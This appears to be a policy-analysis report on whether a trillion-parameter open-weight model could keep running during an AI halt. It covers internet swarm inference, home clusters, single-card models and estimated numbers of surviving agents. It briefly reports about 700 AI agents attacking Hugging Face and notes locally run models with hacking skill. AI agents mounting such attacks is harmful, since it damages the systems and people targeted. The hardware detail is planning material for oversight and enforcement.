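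Compression reduces the data sent between machines but not the network latency. BloomBee uses a lossless method that separates the more regular bytes of each number from the more random ones before compressing them. If the random half hardly compresses, the method can't shrink the data by much more than 50%. Halving the data would shorten K3's time per token by about a sixth, but it would halve the wait for a long prompt and nearly double the limit on total output. Rounding the vectors to 8 bits would also halve the data, but Chen and colleagues avoid it because it can make the model less accurate.

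Speculative decoding is the only one of these software methods that reduces the number of trips through the pipeline. In vLLM's tests with a draft model that guesses seven tokens at a time, K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per step on code and 2.6 on creative writing. Inside one server, the extra guesses add almost no time. In the swarm, each trip carries vectors for eight positions, which take 4.5 seconds to send at 100 megabits a second. Speculative decoding therefore makes the swarm about a quarter faster on code but slower on creative writing.

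Chen and colleagues had the same problem and added a small classifier that discards unpromising guesses before they leave the machine. Speculative decoding becomes more useful as the delay grows, because it sends extra data to make fewer trips. At 50 ms per hop, it would make the swarm 2.7 times as fast on code, cutting the time per token from 5.4 to 2.0 seconds. It would need new software, since SemiAnalysis couldn't get speculative decoding to work even with a two-server pipeline in a data center.

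Using fewer and larger machines improves everything at once, because each hop that disappears takes its delay, its data and its risk of failure with it. Tong and colleagues build this into Parallax, which compares possible arrangements by a score:

score = k^α / ( T + (s / k) × r )

Here k is the number of replicas, s is the total number of pipeline stages across them, T is the computing time for one replica, r is the average delay per hop, and α sets how much weight extra replicas get. Parallax can therefore trade a little speed for more replicas, or the reverse. But with K3 on gaming cards, s / k is 93 in every possible arrangement, so there is no such tradeoff to make until larger machines join.

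BloomBee is designed to fit more layers on each machine by moving the KV cache to ordinary memory. This works for models with large caches and small layers, but K3 has a small cache and large layers. Even with no cache, a 32 GB card is 1.6 GB too small to hold two layers. Compressing the weights works better. At 2.5 bits per weight, two layers fit on a 24 GB card, which cuts the pipeline to 47 machines and almost doubles the speed, though it is unknown how much ability the model would lose.

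Desktop machines with 128 GB can hold six layers each, so 16 of them are enough and the link delay falls to 0.16 seconds. But machines like Nvidia's DGX Spark read their memory at only about 270 GB a second, so computing takes half a second per token and becomes the main limit. Moving the machines closer together also reduces the link delay. The 93 gaming cards would produce perhaps two to four tokens a second on the local network of a university or a large office, where messages take less than a millisecond.

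The three H100 servers in different cities benefit most from the other remedies because they have so few hops. If each check of eight positions took 35 ms of computing, speculative decoding would raise their speed for one user from about 8 tokens a second to about 35 on code and 19 on creative writing. Their busier link, at 1 gigabit a second, could carry a total of 1,200 tokens a second across many users. The internet would then no longer be the main obstacle, but each machine is a data-center server that costs far more than a gaming computer.

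## What have internet-wide inference systems achieved in tests?

Nobody seems to have published a test of a swarm running a model as large as Kimi K3. The published tests over internet links used models with 7 to 180 billion parameters. Their results still help check the calculations for K3, because they include the time machines actually spent waiting for each other.

### Petals

In the largest detailed test over the real internet, *PETALS* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) ran the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on 14 servers belonging to individuals and university labs in Europe and North America. Each server had a gaming or workstation card with 11 to 24 GB of memory and a connection of 100 to 1,000 megabits a second. Together they produced 0.83 tokens a second for one user, and 0.79 when the text grew to 2,048 tokens.

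The alternative at the time was offloading, which took at least 5.5 seconds per token even with ideal hardware. Petals was 4.6 times as fast. Real offloading software was much slower than the ideal, and Borzunov and colleagues reported that Petals was up to ten times as fast overall. This advantage nearly disappeared for bulk work. When the 14 servers processed 64 texts of 128 tokens in parallel, they handled 179 tokens a second, compared with 170 for ideal offloading. The comparison also favors Petals more than it would today, because BLOOM is not a mixture of experts, so offloading had to load all its weights for every token.

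In 2023, the same group measured how much of the slowness came from the network. They simulated different connections and recorded tokens per second for one user:

| Model and hardware | 1 gigabit a second, round trip under 5 ms | 100 megabits a second, under 5 ms | 100 megabits a second, 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), 3 T4s | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.57 |
| BLOOM, 3 A100s | 1.71 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
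| BLOOM, 12 smaller virtual servers | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0.57 |

A tenfold cut in bandwidth made almost no difference. The longer round trip added about 0.2 seconds per token with three servers and 0.95 seconds with twelve, or roughly 65 to 80 ms per server, as the formula for a pipeline predicts. K3 would depend more on bandwidth than BLOOM did, because its attention residuals make the messages much larger.

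Generation was slower still when several people shared the system. When ten people used ten gaming cards at once, each person got 1.05 tokens a second over short links and 0.34 over long ones.

The group also tested how Petals handles failures, using a 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM on four GPUs in one computer. When one transfer in a thousand failed, Petals generated a 1,024-token text at 7.8 tokens a second, while software that restarted after each failure averaged 0.5. When one in a hundred failed, Petals slowed to 2.2 tokens a second, and the restarting software had not finished after an hour. Without failures, Petals was about a third slower than the restarting software, a gap Borzunov and colleagues attribute to Petals' less mature code.

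In December 2025, Sun and colleagues showed that a better allocation of layers could make Petals much faster. They ran BLOOM on emulated networks, with a new request arriving every two or ten seconds. Petals averaged between 3.8 and 7.1 seconds per token, including the wait for the first token, and the new allocation cut this to between 1 and 2 seconds. Petals had put 53 of BLOOM's 70 layers on each A100, which left so little memory for caches that new requests had to queue. Sun and colleagues put only 41 layers on each. The delay between machines stayed the same, so most of the time saved was queueing time.

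Petals also had a public swarm that anyone could join. Its project page advertises up to 6 tokens a second for Llama 2 and up to 4 for Falcon, which has 180 billion parameters. Those are best cases, and the Llama figure is well above the 2.29 tokens a second measured in the controlled test with three T4s (low-end data-center cards).

Development then slowed to a stop. RepositoryStats' *bigscience-workshop / petals* dates the latest release to September 2023. The last change to the code came a year later, according to Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software. The developers had not formally closed the project by June 2026. In a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, they invite volunteers to host Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters), but no published speed for it has turned up. It is unclear whether enough volunteers remain online to run any large model.

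### Parallax and HexGen

Most tests of the systems that followed Petals used smaller models. In September 2025, Tong and colleagues used Parallax to run Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. They ran it on five machines with RTX 5090 gaming cards and two with RTX 4090s, with an average latency of 10 ms between machines. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 64 GB, so one copy needs three of these machines.

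Under the heaviest load, the seven machines running Parallax completed 0.40 requests a second, or one every 2.5 seconds. HexGen, an earlier system that fixes the division of work in advance, completed 0.11. The claim that Parallax is up to 3.6 times as fast comes from this comparison. The average gain across all the tests was 1.58 times. With 8-bit weights and another set of conversations, the gain was 1.3 times (0.43 requests a second against 0.33).

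Requests per second are hard to compare with the other results. If a typical answer had 300 tokens, 0.40 requests a second would be a total of 120 tokens a second. Tong and colleagues' response times don't help with the conversion. One average is 37.6 ms, which is too short for a whole answer, since a single token would need about 30 ms just to travel through three machines 10 ms apart.

Tong and colleagues describe the machines as volunteer nodes in their abstract, but they set them up in several data centers and connected them over public networks. The test therefore included real internet delays but not slow home uploads or owners who switch off their computers.

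### BloomBee, Helix and DeServe

In April 2026, Chen and colleagues published the most thorough measurements of how bandwidth affects inference. They tested BloomBee on LLaMA models with 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. In one cluster, they limited the links to between 20 and 500 megabits a second and compared the results with those at the cluster's full 45 gigabits a second. They also built a network with one GPU each in California, New Jersey and Canada, with links of 280 to 643 megabits a second.

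The table gives results for the 30-billion-parameter model with a batch of 32 conversations. Helix, one of the two older systems in the comparison, chooses machines and routes as if maximizing the flow through a network of pipes. The totals for Helix and Petals on the slow link are calculated from the speedups that Chen and colleagues report.

| System | 20 megabits a second, total tokens per second | Per conversation | Three real sites, total tokens per second | Per conversation |
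|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 46 | 1.4 | 66 | 2.1 |
| Petals | 38 | 1.2 | 89 | 2.8 |
| BloomBee | 67 | 2.1 | 108 | 3.4 |

A person could read along at 3.4 tokens a second, but this model has about 1% of K3's parameters and fits on three cards, and the conversations were only 128 tokens long. Chen and colleagues intend BloomBee for offline work. DeServe, a 2025 system they cite, is also meant for offline work.

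Chen and colleagues ran the competing systems themselves, as Tong and colleagues did with HexGen. Developers usually know best how to tune their own software, so the older systems might do somewhat better if their own developers ran them. Still, Petals beat the newer Helix on the real network.

The individual techniques performed much as the calculations for K3 suggest. On the slowest link, compression alone raised BloomBee's total output by 18%, micro-batches alone by 40%, and the two together by 76%. Compression shrank the messages by only a quarter in this test, from 416 to 313 kilobytes, compared with more than half in a separate test on a smaller model. It may therefore not halve K3's traffic.

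Speculative decoding helped only on faster networks. It raised total throughput by 12.5% at 45 gigabits a second and by 1% at 500 megabits. At 250 megabits, it cut throughput from 95 to 75 tokens a second, even after BloomBee had discarded the least promising guessed tokens. A batch of 32 makes the slowdown worse because every conversation sends its own guesses. A swarm with a single user could therefore still gain from speculation.

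K3 would send far more data over the same links. For a batch of 32 conversations, it would send about 4.1 megabytes over each of its last links at every step, ten times as much as LLaMA-30B. At 20 megabits a second, each of those transfers would take 1.7 seconds.

### A model with 975 billion parameters, on a local network

No 2026 test of a model above 200 billion parameters over real internet links seems to be public, though an obscure one could easily exist. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests over the public internet, with round trips of 78 to 85 ms, but only for models of 7 and 12 billion parameters, which run partly on a local GPU and partly on a rented one.

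Berenbaum, Parij and Venkatachalam (2026), in *Cascadia*, ran a model much closer to K3's size, but with all the machines on one local network. Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model, has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. They split it across eleven PCs, each with 64 GB of memory and an Intel processor with built-in graphics, but no separate graphics card. Each PC held six of the model's 66 layers, and ordinary gigabit Ethernet connected the PCs.

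With one request at a time, the PCs averaged 5.7 tokens a second over twelve prompts. The speed ranged from 3.6 for a list of tips to 10.9 for true-or-false questions, partly because the software guesses upcoming tokens and repetitive text is easier to guess. With 88 conversations at once, total output peaked at 60 tokens a second, or 0.7 per conversation. Most of these tests used short prompts. With prompts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model found a code hidden in the text in all 19 answers. But the time to the first token grew faster than the length of the prompt, because part of the work ran on a single processor core.

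On the slowest prompt, the eleven PCs took 0.28 seconds per token. If they were in different homes, eleven hops of 10 ms each, plus the time to send the data at 100 megabits a second, would add an estimated 0.13 seconds and reduce the speed to about 2.4 tokens a second. With 50 ms per hop, the speed would be about 1.2 tokens a second.

Total output would fall less, because the machines can work on other conversations while one token is traveling. Each token's message is 25 kilobytes, so 60 tokens a second require about 12 megabits a second on each link, which many home connections can upload. A trillion-parameter swarm on the internet therefore looks feasible for patient users, though nobody has shown one working.

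### Networks that split models and networks that don't

Many services call themselves distributed AI networks, but the term covers two arrangements. Some split one model across several owners' machines, as Petals did. Others send each request to a single machine that holds the whole model. In the second arrangement, new members let the network run more copies or a wider choice of models, but they can't help it run a larger model. Such a network of a thousand gaming computers with 24 GB cards could serve a thousand copies of a small model, but it couldn't run K3.

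Mesh LLM, which has a public network and also lets groups set up private ones, can run a model on one machine or split it across several. McKelvey (2026), in *Mesh LLM*, explains how it works on the blog of Iroh, the open-source networking software that Mesh LLM uses. A user's computer runs the model itself if it can. Otherwise it may pass the request to another member who has the model loaded. If a model is too big for any single machine, several machines split it and form a pipeline. The catalog has more than 40 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. McKelvey gives no speeds, so it isn't clear whether a model that large would be fast enough to use when split.

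SwarmLLM also has a public network and can split a model across machines. Its developers published new speed measurements in August 2026, but the only model size they give for tests across machines is 7 billion parameters. In that test, reusing another machine's cache for the beginning of a prompt made the first token appear 12.9 times as fast. A model that small fits on one gaming card, so it would rarely need splitting.

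Outsiders can find it hard to tell which arrangement a network uses. With Mesh LLM, the user's application sends its requests to the same local address whichever arrangement is used, and gets no information about where the model ran. For other networks that pool GPUs from many owners, such as Chutes and Nosana, the total number of GPUs doesn't show which arrangement they use either.

Speed is a better clue. A service that gives each user 100 tokens a second must produce a token every 10 ms on average, and a single hop between two homes could take that long. Speculative decoding might allow time for a few hops, but not dozens. A service this fast that offers a model of K3's size must be running it in one place, on hardware like a small cloud's. Networks that charge for their services have good reason to do this, because a model runs faster and fails less often on one server than when split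 across several.

A government planning a halt therefore needs to know how much memory a routing network's largest machines have and who owns them. If the network's K3 copies run on servers in a few data centers, an order covering those sites would end the K3 service, no matter how many gaming computers stayed online.

### The distance to Kimi K3

K3 has about 16 times as many parameters as BLOOM or Falcon 180B, the largest models with published speeds over the internet. It needs only about nine times as much memory as BLOOM did on Petals, because Petals stored BLOOM at 8 bits per parameter and K3 averages 4.5. K3 also needs less arithmetic per token, because it uses 104 billion parameters for each token while BLOOM uses all 176 billion.

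Each of Cascadia's PCs could hold three of K3's layers, so 31 of them could hold the whole model. But K3 in its published form requires reading about 140 GB of weights per token, compared with 27 GB for Cascadia's compressed version of Inkling. If computing time rose in proportion, the PCs would need about 1.5 seconds to compute each token, and the swarm would produce perhaps half a token per second over the internet. Compressing K3's attention weights to 8 bits, as Berenbaum and colleagues did with Inkling's, would recover some of the lost speed.

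Many of the remaining obstacles are engineering problems. Berenbaum and colleagues had to write a custom engine for one model. A swarm running K3 would need similar work, plus software to handle the model's attention residuals and restore its caches when a machine drops out. Planning which machine holds which layers is already easy. Parallax's planner divided a model among 256 GPUs in less than 9 ms. Getting more bandwidth is mostly a matter of money, since faster connections exist in many places. The memory in ordinary computers will probably keep growing.

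Signal travel time limits how fast a pipeline can run. If neighboring machines are 1,000 kilometers apart, light in optical fiber takes 5 ms for each hop. Even with infinitely fast chips and perfect software, a pipeline of 93 gaming cards could then make at most about two trips a second for one conversation. The limit would be six trips with 31 PCs and 67 with three servers. Speculative decoding can produce several tokens per trip, but only fewer machines or shorter distances can raise the limit on trips per second.

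## What can a single privately owned machine run?

A computer that holds a whole model doesn't have to wait for data to cross the internet, but it needs enough memory. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,561 GB, almost 50 times the memory of a 32 GB gaming card. Some hobbyists keep most of the model in ordinary memory or on disk, and others link several large-memory computers in one room. Both methods can run K3, at speeds from one token every three seconds to about 20 tokens a second.

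### Keeping experts outside the graphics card

Offloading works well for mixture-of-experts models because generating each token uses only a small part of the model. A trillion-parameter model without experts would take up about 560 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, and the machine would have to read all of it for every token. Moonshot's older Kimi K2.5 also has a trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active for each token, so the machine reads about 18 GB.

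The operator can also choose where to store different weights. Every token uses the attention weights, the shared experts and the router, so they are best kept in the graphics card's memory. The other experts take up most of the space, but the model rarely uses any particular one, so they can stay in the computer's ordinary memory. The main processor usually does the arithmetic for those experts, which avoids copying their weights to the card.

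If ordinary memory is also too small, software can read the chosen experts from disk for each token, a method called "streaming experts". Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about running models at home, reports that one user used it to run K2.5 on a laptop with 96 GB of memory, and another used it to run a 397-billion-parameter model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second.

### The speed ceiling

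For a single conversation without speculative decoding, a machine can't produce tokens faster than it can read the weights they need:

tokens per second ≤ B / R

B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and R is the number of bytes the machine reads per token. For K3 as published, R is about 140 GB, of which 26 GB is for the chosen experts and 114 GB is for the weights that Moonshot left at 16 bits. Compressing the 16-bit weights to 4 bits and the experts to 3 bits reduces R to about 44 GB.

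| Where the weights are | Bandwidth | Kimi K2.5 (18 GB per token) | Compressed K3 (44 GB) | K3 as published (140 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast laptop disk | 12.8 GB/s | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Eight modules of server memory | 410 GB/s | 23 | 9 | 3 |
| Mac with an M3 Ultra chip | 819 GB/s | 45 | 19 | 6 |

The last three columns give the maximum number of tokens per second, without accounting for whether the model fits in memory. The largest M3 Ultra Mac has 512 GB, which is far too little for K3 and slightly too little for K2.5 at 4.5 bits per weight. The server figure uses Ma and Patterson's bandwidth of 51 GB a second per module, and the Mac's bandwidth comes from Willison.

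When some weights are in fast memory and others in slow memory, the reading times add up:

time per token ≥ R_fast / B_fast + R_slow / B_slow

Reading from the slower storage usually takes most of the time. If a laptop keeps 27 GB of compressed K3 in memory and reads the other 17 GB from disk, the part in memory takes about 0.1 seconds per token and the part on disk 1.3 seconds.

### Tests on one computer

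The best-known home test is by APFrisco, a hobbyist on Reddit, who reports running K2.5 at about 4 tokens a second with one RTX 3060, a gaming card with 12 GB of memory (original post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *768GB of cheap Intel Optane DIMM memory sticks*). Most of the model was in 768 GB of Optane, a discontinued Intel memory that costs much less second-hand than ordinary memory. The machine also used 192 GB of ordinary memory as a cache.

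The ceiling formula makes this speed plausible. That computer's ordinary memory can deliver 128 GB a second. If Optane is two to three times slower, it delivers 43 to 64 GB a second, which allows 2.4 to 3.6 tokens a second. The cache and the graphics card would raise the token rate somewhat.

K3 itself runs from the disk of a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory, using a program called WASTE. WASTE's developers report 0.32 to 0.34 tokens a second, about half the ceiling. At that speed, a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before answering would take 17 hours. The model reads a prompt hardly faster than it writes, so a 2,000-token prompt takes over an hour. The 3-bit experts also differ from the originals by 19% on average, and nobody has published a thorough test of how much ability the model loses.

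K3 can run faster on a machine with more RAM. 0dev's *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* reports that a user reached that speed with a 2-bit version on a computer with 768 GB of RAM and two RTX 5090 cards. Another user got only 0.23 tokens per second from a high-end workstation, according to 0dev's *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp*. Both are second-hand reports of single tests, so they give only a rough idea of the speed to expect.

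A large Mac is a better match for trillion-parameter models. The software project oMLX lists a speed of 20.5 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6 on one Mac with 512 GB of memory, which is a third of the theoretical maximum. The weights, at 3.3 bits each, and the cache took up 401 GB. Running four conversations at once only doubled the total output, so each one ran at about half speed.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 748 billion parameters, may be the most worrying case for emergency planning. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) reports that Axel Labs, a software developer, ran the model at its official precision on a single RTX 4090 and a large amount of ordinary memory. The model scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test. One private computer can therefore run a model with strong hacking skills, though perhaps slowly.

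### Several computers in one room

Four 512 GB Macs can hold K3 between them. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes a test by Alex Ziskind, who reviews AI hardware. Ziskind used a version of K3 compressed to 817 GB, or about 2.3 bits per parameter, and got 14.7 tokens a second. The cluster took four hours to build a web application, while a cloud service took 15 minutes. The cloud service used different, closed models, so speed may not explain the whole gap. Each Mac cost about $16,000, and Apple has since discontinued the 512 GB configuration.

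The links between computers affect how fast a model runs, even when the computers share a desk. In December 2025, Apple introduced direct memory access between Macs, which lets one computer reach another's memory while bypassing the usual network software. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports that this raised the speed of Kimi K2 on linked Macs from 5 to 25 tokens a second.

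Nvidia's DGX Spark and similar desktop machines have less memory each, but a group of them can run K3 with its original weights. In *Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster*, a user called ciprianveg describes running it at home on sixteen of these machines, eight of which belonged to a brother. In real use, the cluster produced about 15 tokens a second at first and 8.8 once the conversation reached 64,000 tokens. ciprianveg judged these speeds too slow for coding agents. The first tests had suggested over 21 tokens a second, but the model was repeating itself, which makes speculative decoding unusually fast.

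With better software, ciprianveg now finds the cluster usable for coding. Later posts in the same discussion report 21 tokens a second for short conversations, 13 at 60,000 tokens and 11 at 120,000. The cluster takes almost three minutes to read a 120,000-token prompt. The same 16 machines in different homes would produce an estimated 1.3 tokens a second over the internet, so putting them in one room makes K3 about 16 times as fast.

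Another participant estimated that the cluster uses just over 2,000 watts, about as much as an electric kettle. A similar cluster should also run K3.1 Pro, which is the same size, once the software supports its changed attention layers. A household or small office can therefore run a full copy of the best open-weight model for about $100,000.

Smaller models need fewer machines. In *GLM-5.2 on a 4× GB10 cluster*, a user reports running the model at about 22 tokens a second on four machines. The user had removed 15% of the model's experts to save memory, which left it with 636 billion parameters.

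### The best models for one graphics card

Most owners of gaming computers have only one graphics card and far less than 768 GB of memory. One of the strongest models they can run is Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba published in August 2026. It has 27 billion parameters and no separate experts. At 16 bits per weight, it takes up 54 GB, which is too much for any gaming card. A 4-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B, a model of the same size, takes up 16.8 GB (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.6-27B*).

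The cache leaves room for long conversations. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers store something for every token: two vectors for each of four attention heads, with 256 numbers per vector. At two bytes per number:

cache per token = 16 × 2 × 4 × 256 × 2 bytes ≈ 66 kilobytes

A 24 GB card with 16.8 GB of weights therefore has room for about 100,000 tokens.

The table compares Qwen3.8-27B with the closed models on Qwen's own lists. The scores are percentages from Qwen's pages for the 27-billion-parameter model and for its largest model. Claude Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026. The other closed models were among the best available in August, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones.

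| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (agents working in a terminal) | 73.0 | 78.2 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro (changes to existing software) | 61.7 | 53.4 | 69.2 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 42.2 | not given | 59.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (whole software projects) | 42.3 | 47.6 | 69.4 | not given | not given |

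Qwen3.8-27B also does well on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer through its screen. It scores 84.3%, compared with 72.7% for Opus 4.6.

Some of these comparisons give the small model an advantage. For SWE-bench Pro, Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own models but used Anthropic's published score for Opus 4.6. Users on the model's page complain that Qwen3.8-27B thinks for a very long time by default, which raises its scores but makes it slow. The model does beat Opus 4.6 on some outside tests, including OSWorld-Verified, although one user says it wins only on Alibaba's own tests.

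Home users run a compressed copy, which may do worse than the version Qwen tested, but results for a related model are encouraging. *Qwopus-3.6-27B-Coder* reports that a roughly 5-bit version of that model, with thinking switched off, solved 67% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an easier test than SWE-bench Pro. This version ran at about 100 tokens a second on an RTX 5090.

Qwen's page gives no scores for hacking, so it is unclear how well the best single-card models attack software. In October 2026, before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models of any size six to seven months behind closed models. The lag for single-card models is probably longer. But developers can train a small model for one kind of work. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes an example, Cisco's Antares 1B, a one-billion-parameter model for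 security tasks in a terminal.

New models that run on one graphics card appear every few weeks. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on December 3, 2026, has only about 3 billion active parameters, and its 11.5 GB lookup table works well in ordinary memory or on disk instead of on the card. With the table stored that way, InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* measured 127 tokens a second on an RTX 3090, a card from 2020. The model ran at 34 tokens a second on a 12 GB RTX 3060.

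### How long frontier ability takes to reach one card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single gaming card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card, an RTX 5090, cost under $2,500. In Epoch AI's data, for example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, just above the 52 of OpenAI's o1, which had come out almost eight months before.

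Epoch AI doesn't seem to have published a newer estimate for a single card, but Qwen's scores suggest the lag is still similar. Qwen3.8-27B scores 89.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The best score in Epoch AI's data from a year earlier was 87%, by xAI's Grok 4. Qwen3.8-27B hasn't caught up with the six-month-old Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. Both results fit a lag of 6 to 12 months, compared with about three months for K3.1 Pro.

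### Why small models keep improving

One reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate many answers written by a large one. In January 2025, DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The distilled model scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 26 for Qwen's own version of the same size, and needed no more memory.

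Better training data has a similar effect. Microsoft trained Phi-4, which has about 15 billion parameters, largely on synthetic text that the company generated. Phi-4 scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, while Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model from three months earlier scored 47%.

Developers also keep finding better ways to train agents. Qwen3.6-27B (April 2026) scored 13.3% on DeepSWE, while Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026), with the same number of parameters, scored 42.2%. Some of the gain may come from longer thinking.

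The savings in memory can be very large. Qwen says that Qwen3.6-27B beats its 397-billion-parameter predecessor on all major coding tests. Willison lists the new model's download at 55.6 GB, compared with 807 GB for the predecessor.

A more general measure is the price of reaching a given benchmark score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that this price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year for the most capable models. The causes are competition, cheaper hardware and more efficient algorithms. Only more efficient algorithms reduce the memory a model needs, so memory requirements probably fall more slowly than prices.

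### Knowledge and long tasks

Benchmark scores may understate how far behind small models are. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks. For example, the recent Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26 billion parameters (about 3 billion active), beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding tests. But in the first independent test of real coding work, it read the code and edited no files, according to Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026).

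Broad knowledge is harder to compress than skill. One of the estimates that Li cites is that a model stores at most 3.6 bits of facts per parameter. At that rate, a model with 27 billion parameters can hold at most about 12 GB of facts. K3 has about 100 times as many parameters. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers specialist knowledge in many fields, Qwen3.8-27B scores 30.8% and Opus 4.6 scores 40%. A small model can make up for some of the missing knowledge by searching the internet or a local library, but it may lack the knowledge needed to choose the right searches.

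The gap also seems wider on long tasks. Qwen3.8-27B is 12 points behind Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench but 27 points behind on NL2Repo-Bench, where the model has to build a whole software project. Errors add up over a long task. If a model completes each step correctly 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it finishes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, compared with only 13% if it completes each step correctly 98% of the time.

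These weaknesses matter more for some dangers than others. Writing an exploit for a known software flaw depends mainly on programming skill, which small models gain quickly. A long research project needs broad knowledge and reliability over many steps, so a model running on a home computer is less likely to match a leading lab's models on that kind of work.

### How fast a hardware limit would become outdated

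A halt could allow private machines only as much memory as would keep today's best models off them. If research continued, later models would reach the same ability with less memory. If the memory needed for a given ability falls by a factor g each year, the time until it fits on a card is:

years = ln(M / m) / ln(g)

M is the memory the model needs today, and m is the memory available on the card. K3.1 Pro needs about 1,561 GB, and a 32 GB card has about 29 GB for weights if some room is left for the cache. A model as capable as K3.1 Pro would fit on one card in about two and a half years if g is 5, or about three and a half years if g is 3.

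Other estimates give earlier dates. In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) summarizes, Ahmad Osman predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. That implies that the memory needed for a given capability falls roughly sixfold each year. Claude Fable 5.1 reached K3.1 Pro's level on the Progress Index in September 2026, so Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months suggests that a single card would reach that level between March and September 2027. These earlier dates are more plausible for coding than for broad knowledge or long projects.

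A halt that stopped only the largest training runs might do little to slow the training of small models on larger models' answers. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens of such answers takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a thousandth of the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do it in a day and a half. Producing the answers on private hardware would take much longer. The cluster of 16 desktop machines, at 21 tokens a second, would need more than seven years. A data center is far faster. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) reports 6,083 tokens a second per GPU on coding-agent work, though that probably includes prompt tokens.

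If the halt also stopped research on training and compression, progress would slow sharply, but enforcement would be harder because experiments on small models need few chips. Models that people had already downloaded would keep their abilities, and owners could still buy more memory or improve the software that runs them. During a halt of a few months, these changes would probably matter little. Over several years, officials would have to keep lowering the hardware limit or find a way to restrict the research.

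## How many copies could run, and how many would be dangerous?

If a halt closed every large site, the small clusters still running could run roughly 27,000 AI agents on a model the size of Kimi K3. An agent here is one conversation in which the model works on a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The true number could be anywhere from about a hundred to over a million, mainly because nobody knows how many cluster owners would run the model. For comparison, about 700 agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI could run about a million if it used all its chips to run agents.

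### From chips to agents

The conversion takes three steps:

usable accelerators = accelerators left × share that can hold a replica × share whose owners run the model

replicas = usable accelerators / accelerators per replica

agents = replicas × conversations served at a useful speed

A replica of K3 needs about 24 H100s. An estimate of 24 H100-equivalents per replica also works fairly well for the newest hardware, because eight B300s can hold a replica and count as about 20 H100-equivalents. The estimate is too high for A100s, because 24 of them can also hold K3 but count as only 7.5 H100-equivalents. Small clusters with many A100s could therefore hold more replicas than the table suggests, but the replicas would run more slowly.

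We assume an agent needs to run at 5 tokens a second or more to be useful. At that speed, memory limits the number of agents. Twenty-four H100s have room for about a million tokens of cache, enough for 4 agents with 250,000 tokens each, 16 with about 60,000, or 64 with about 16,000. The low, middle and high estimates use 4, 16 and 64 agents.

The chip counts are for the end of 2025, the date of Epoch AI's latest full estimates of how many chips the labs use. Case A, in which only the hyperscalers and leading labs stop, uses the broad count minus xAI's chips. Case B, in which every large site stops, uses the narrow count. Case C leaves only private machines, and the table assumes office and university servers hold 5%, 10% or 20% of the narrow count. The percentages in the table are judgments too.

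| Case | H100-equivalents left | Share that can hold a replica | Share whose owners run the model | H100-equivalents running it | Replicas | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 4 million | 40% | 1% | 16,000 | 670 | 2,700 |
| A, middle | 5.2 million | 60% | 10% | 312,000 | 13,000 | 208,000 |
| A, high | 6.5 million | 80% | 50% | 2.6 million | 108,000 | 6.9 million |
| B, low | 300,000 | 20% | 1% | 600 | 25 | 100 |
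| B, middle | 1 million | 40% | 10% | 40,000 | 1,700 | 27,000 |
| B, high | 2 million | 60% | 50% | 600,000 | 25,000 | 1.6 million |
| C, low | 15,000 | 10% | 1% | 15 | 0 or 1 | 0 to 4 |
| C, middle | 100,000 | 20% | 10% | 2,000 | 83 | 1,300 |
| C, high | 400,000 | 40% | 50% | 80,000 | 3,300 | 213,000 |

The low and high rows are extremes, because reaching either would require every assumption to err in the same direction. The low row for case C is certainly too low, since hobbyists already run K3 at home on linked desktop machines. If 100,000 such machines exist and their owners linked 1% of them in groups of sixteen, that would add about 60 replicas, each fast enough to run one or two agents.

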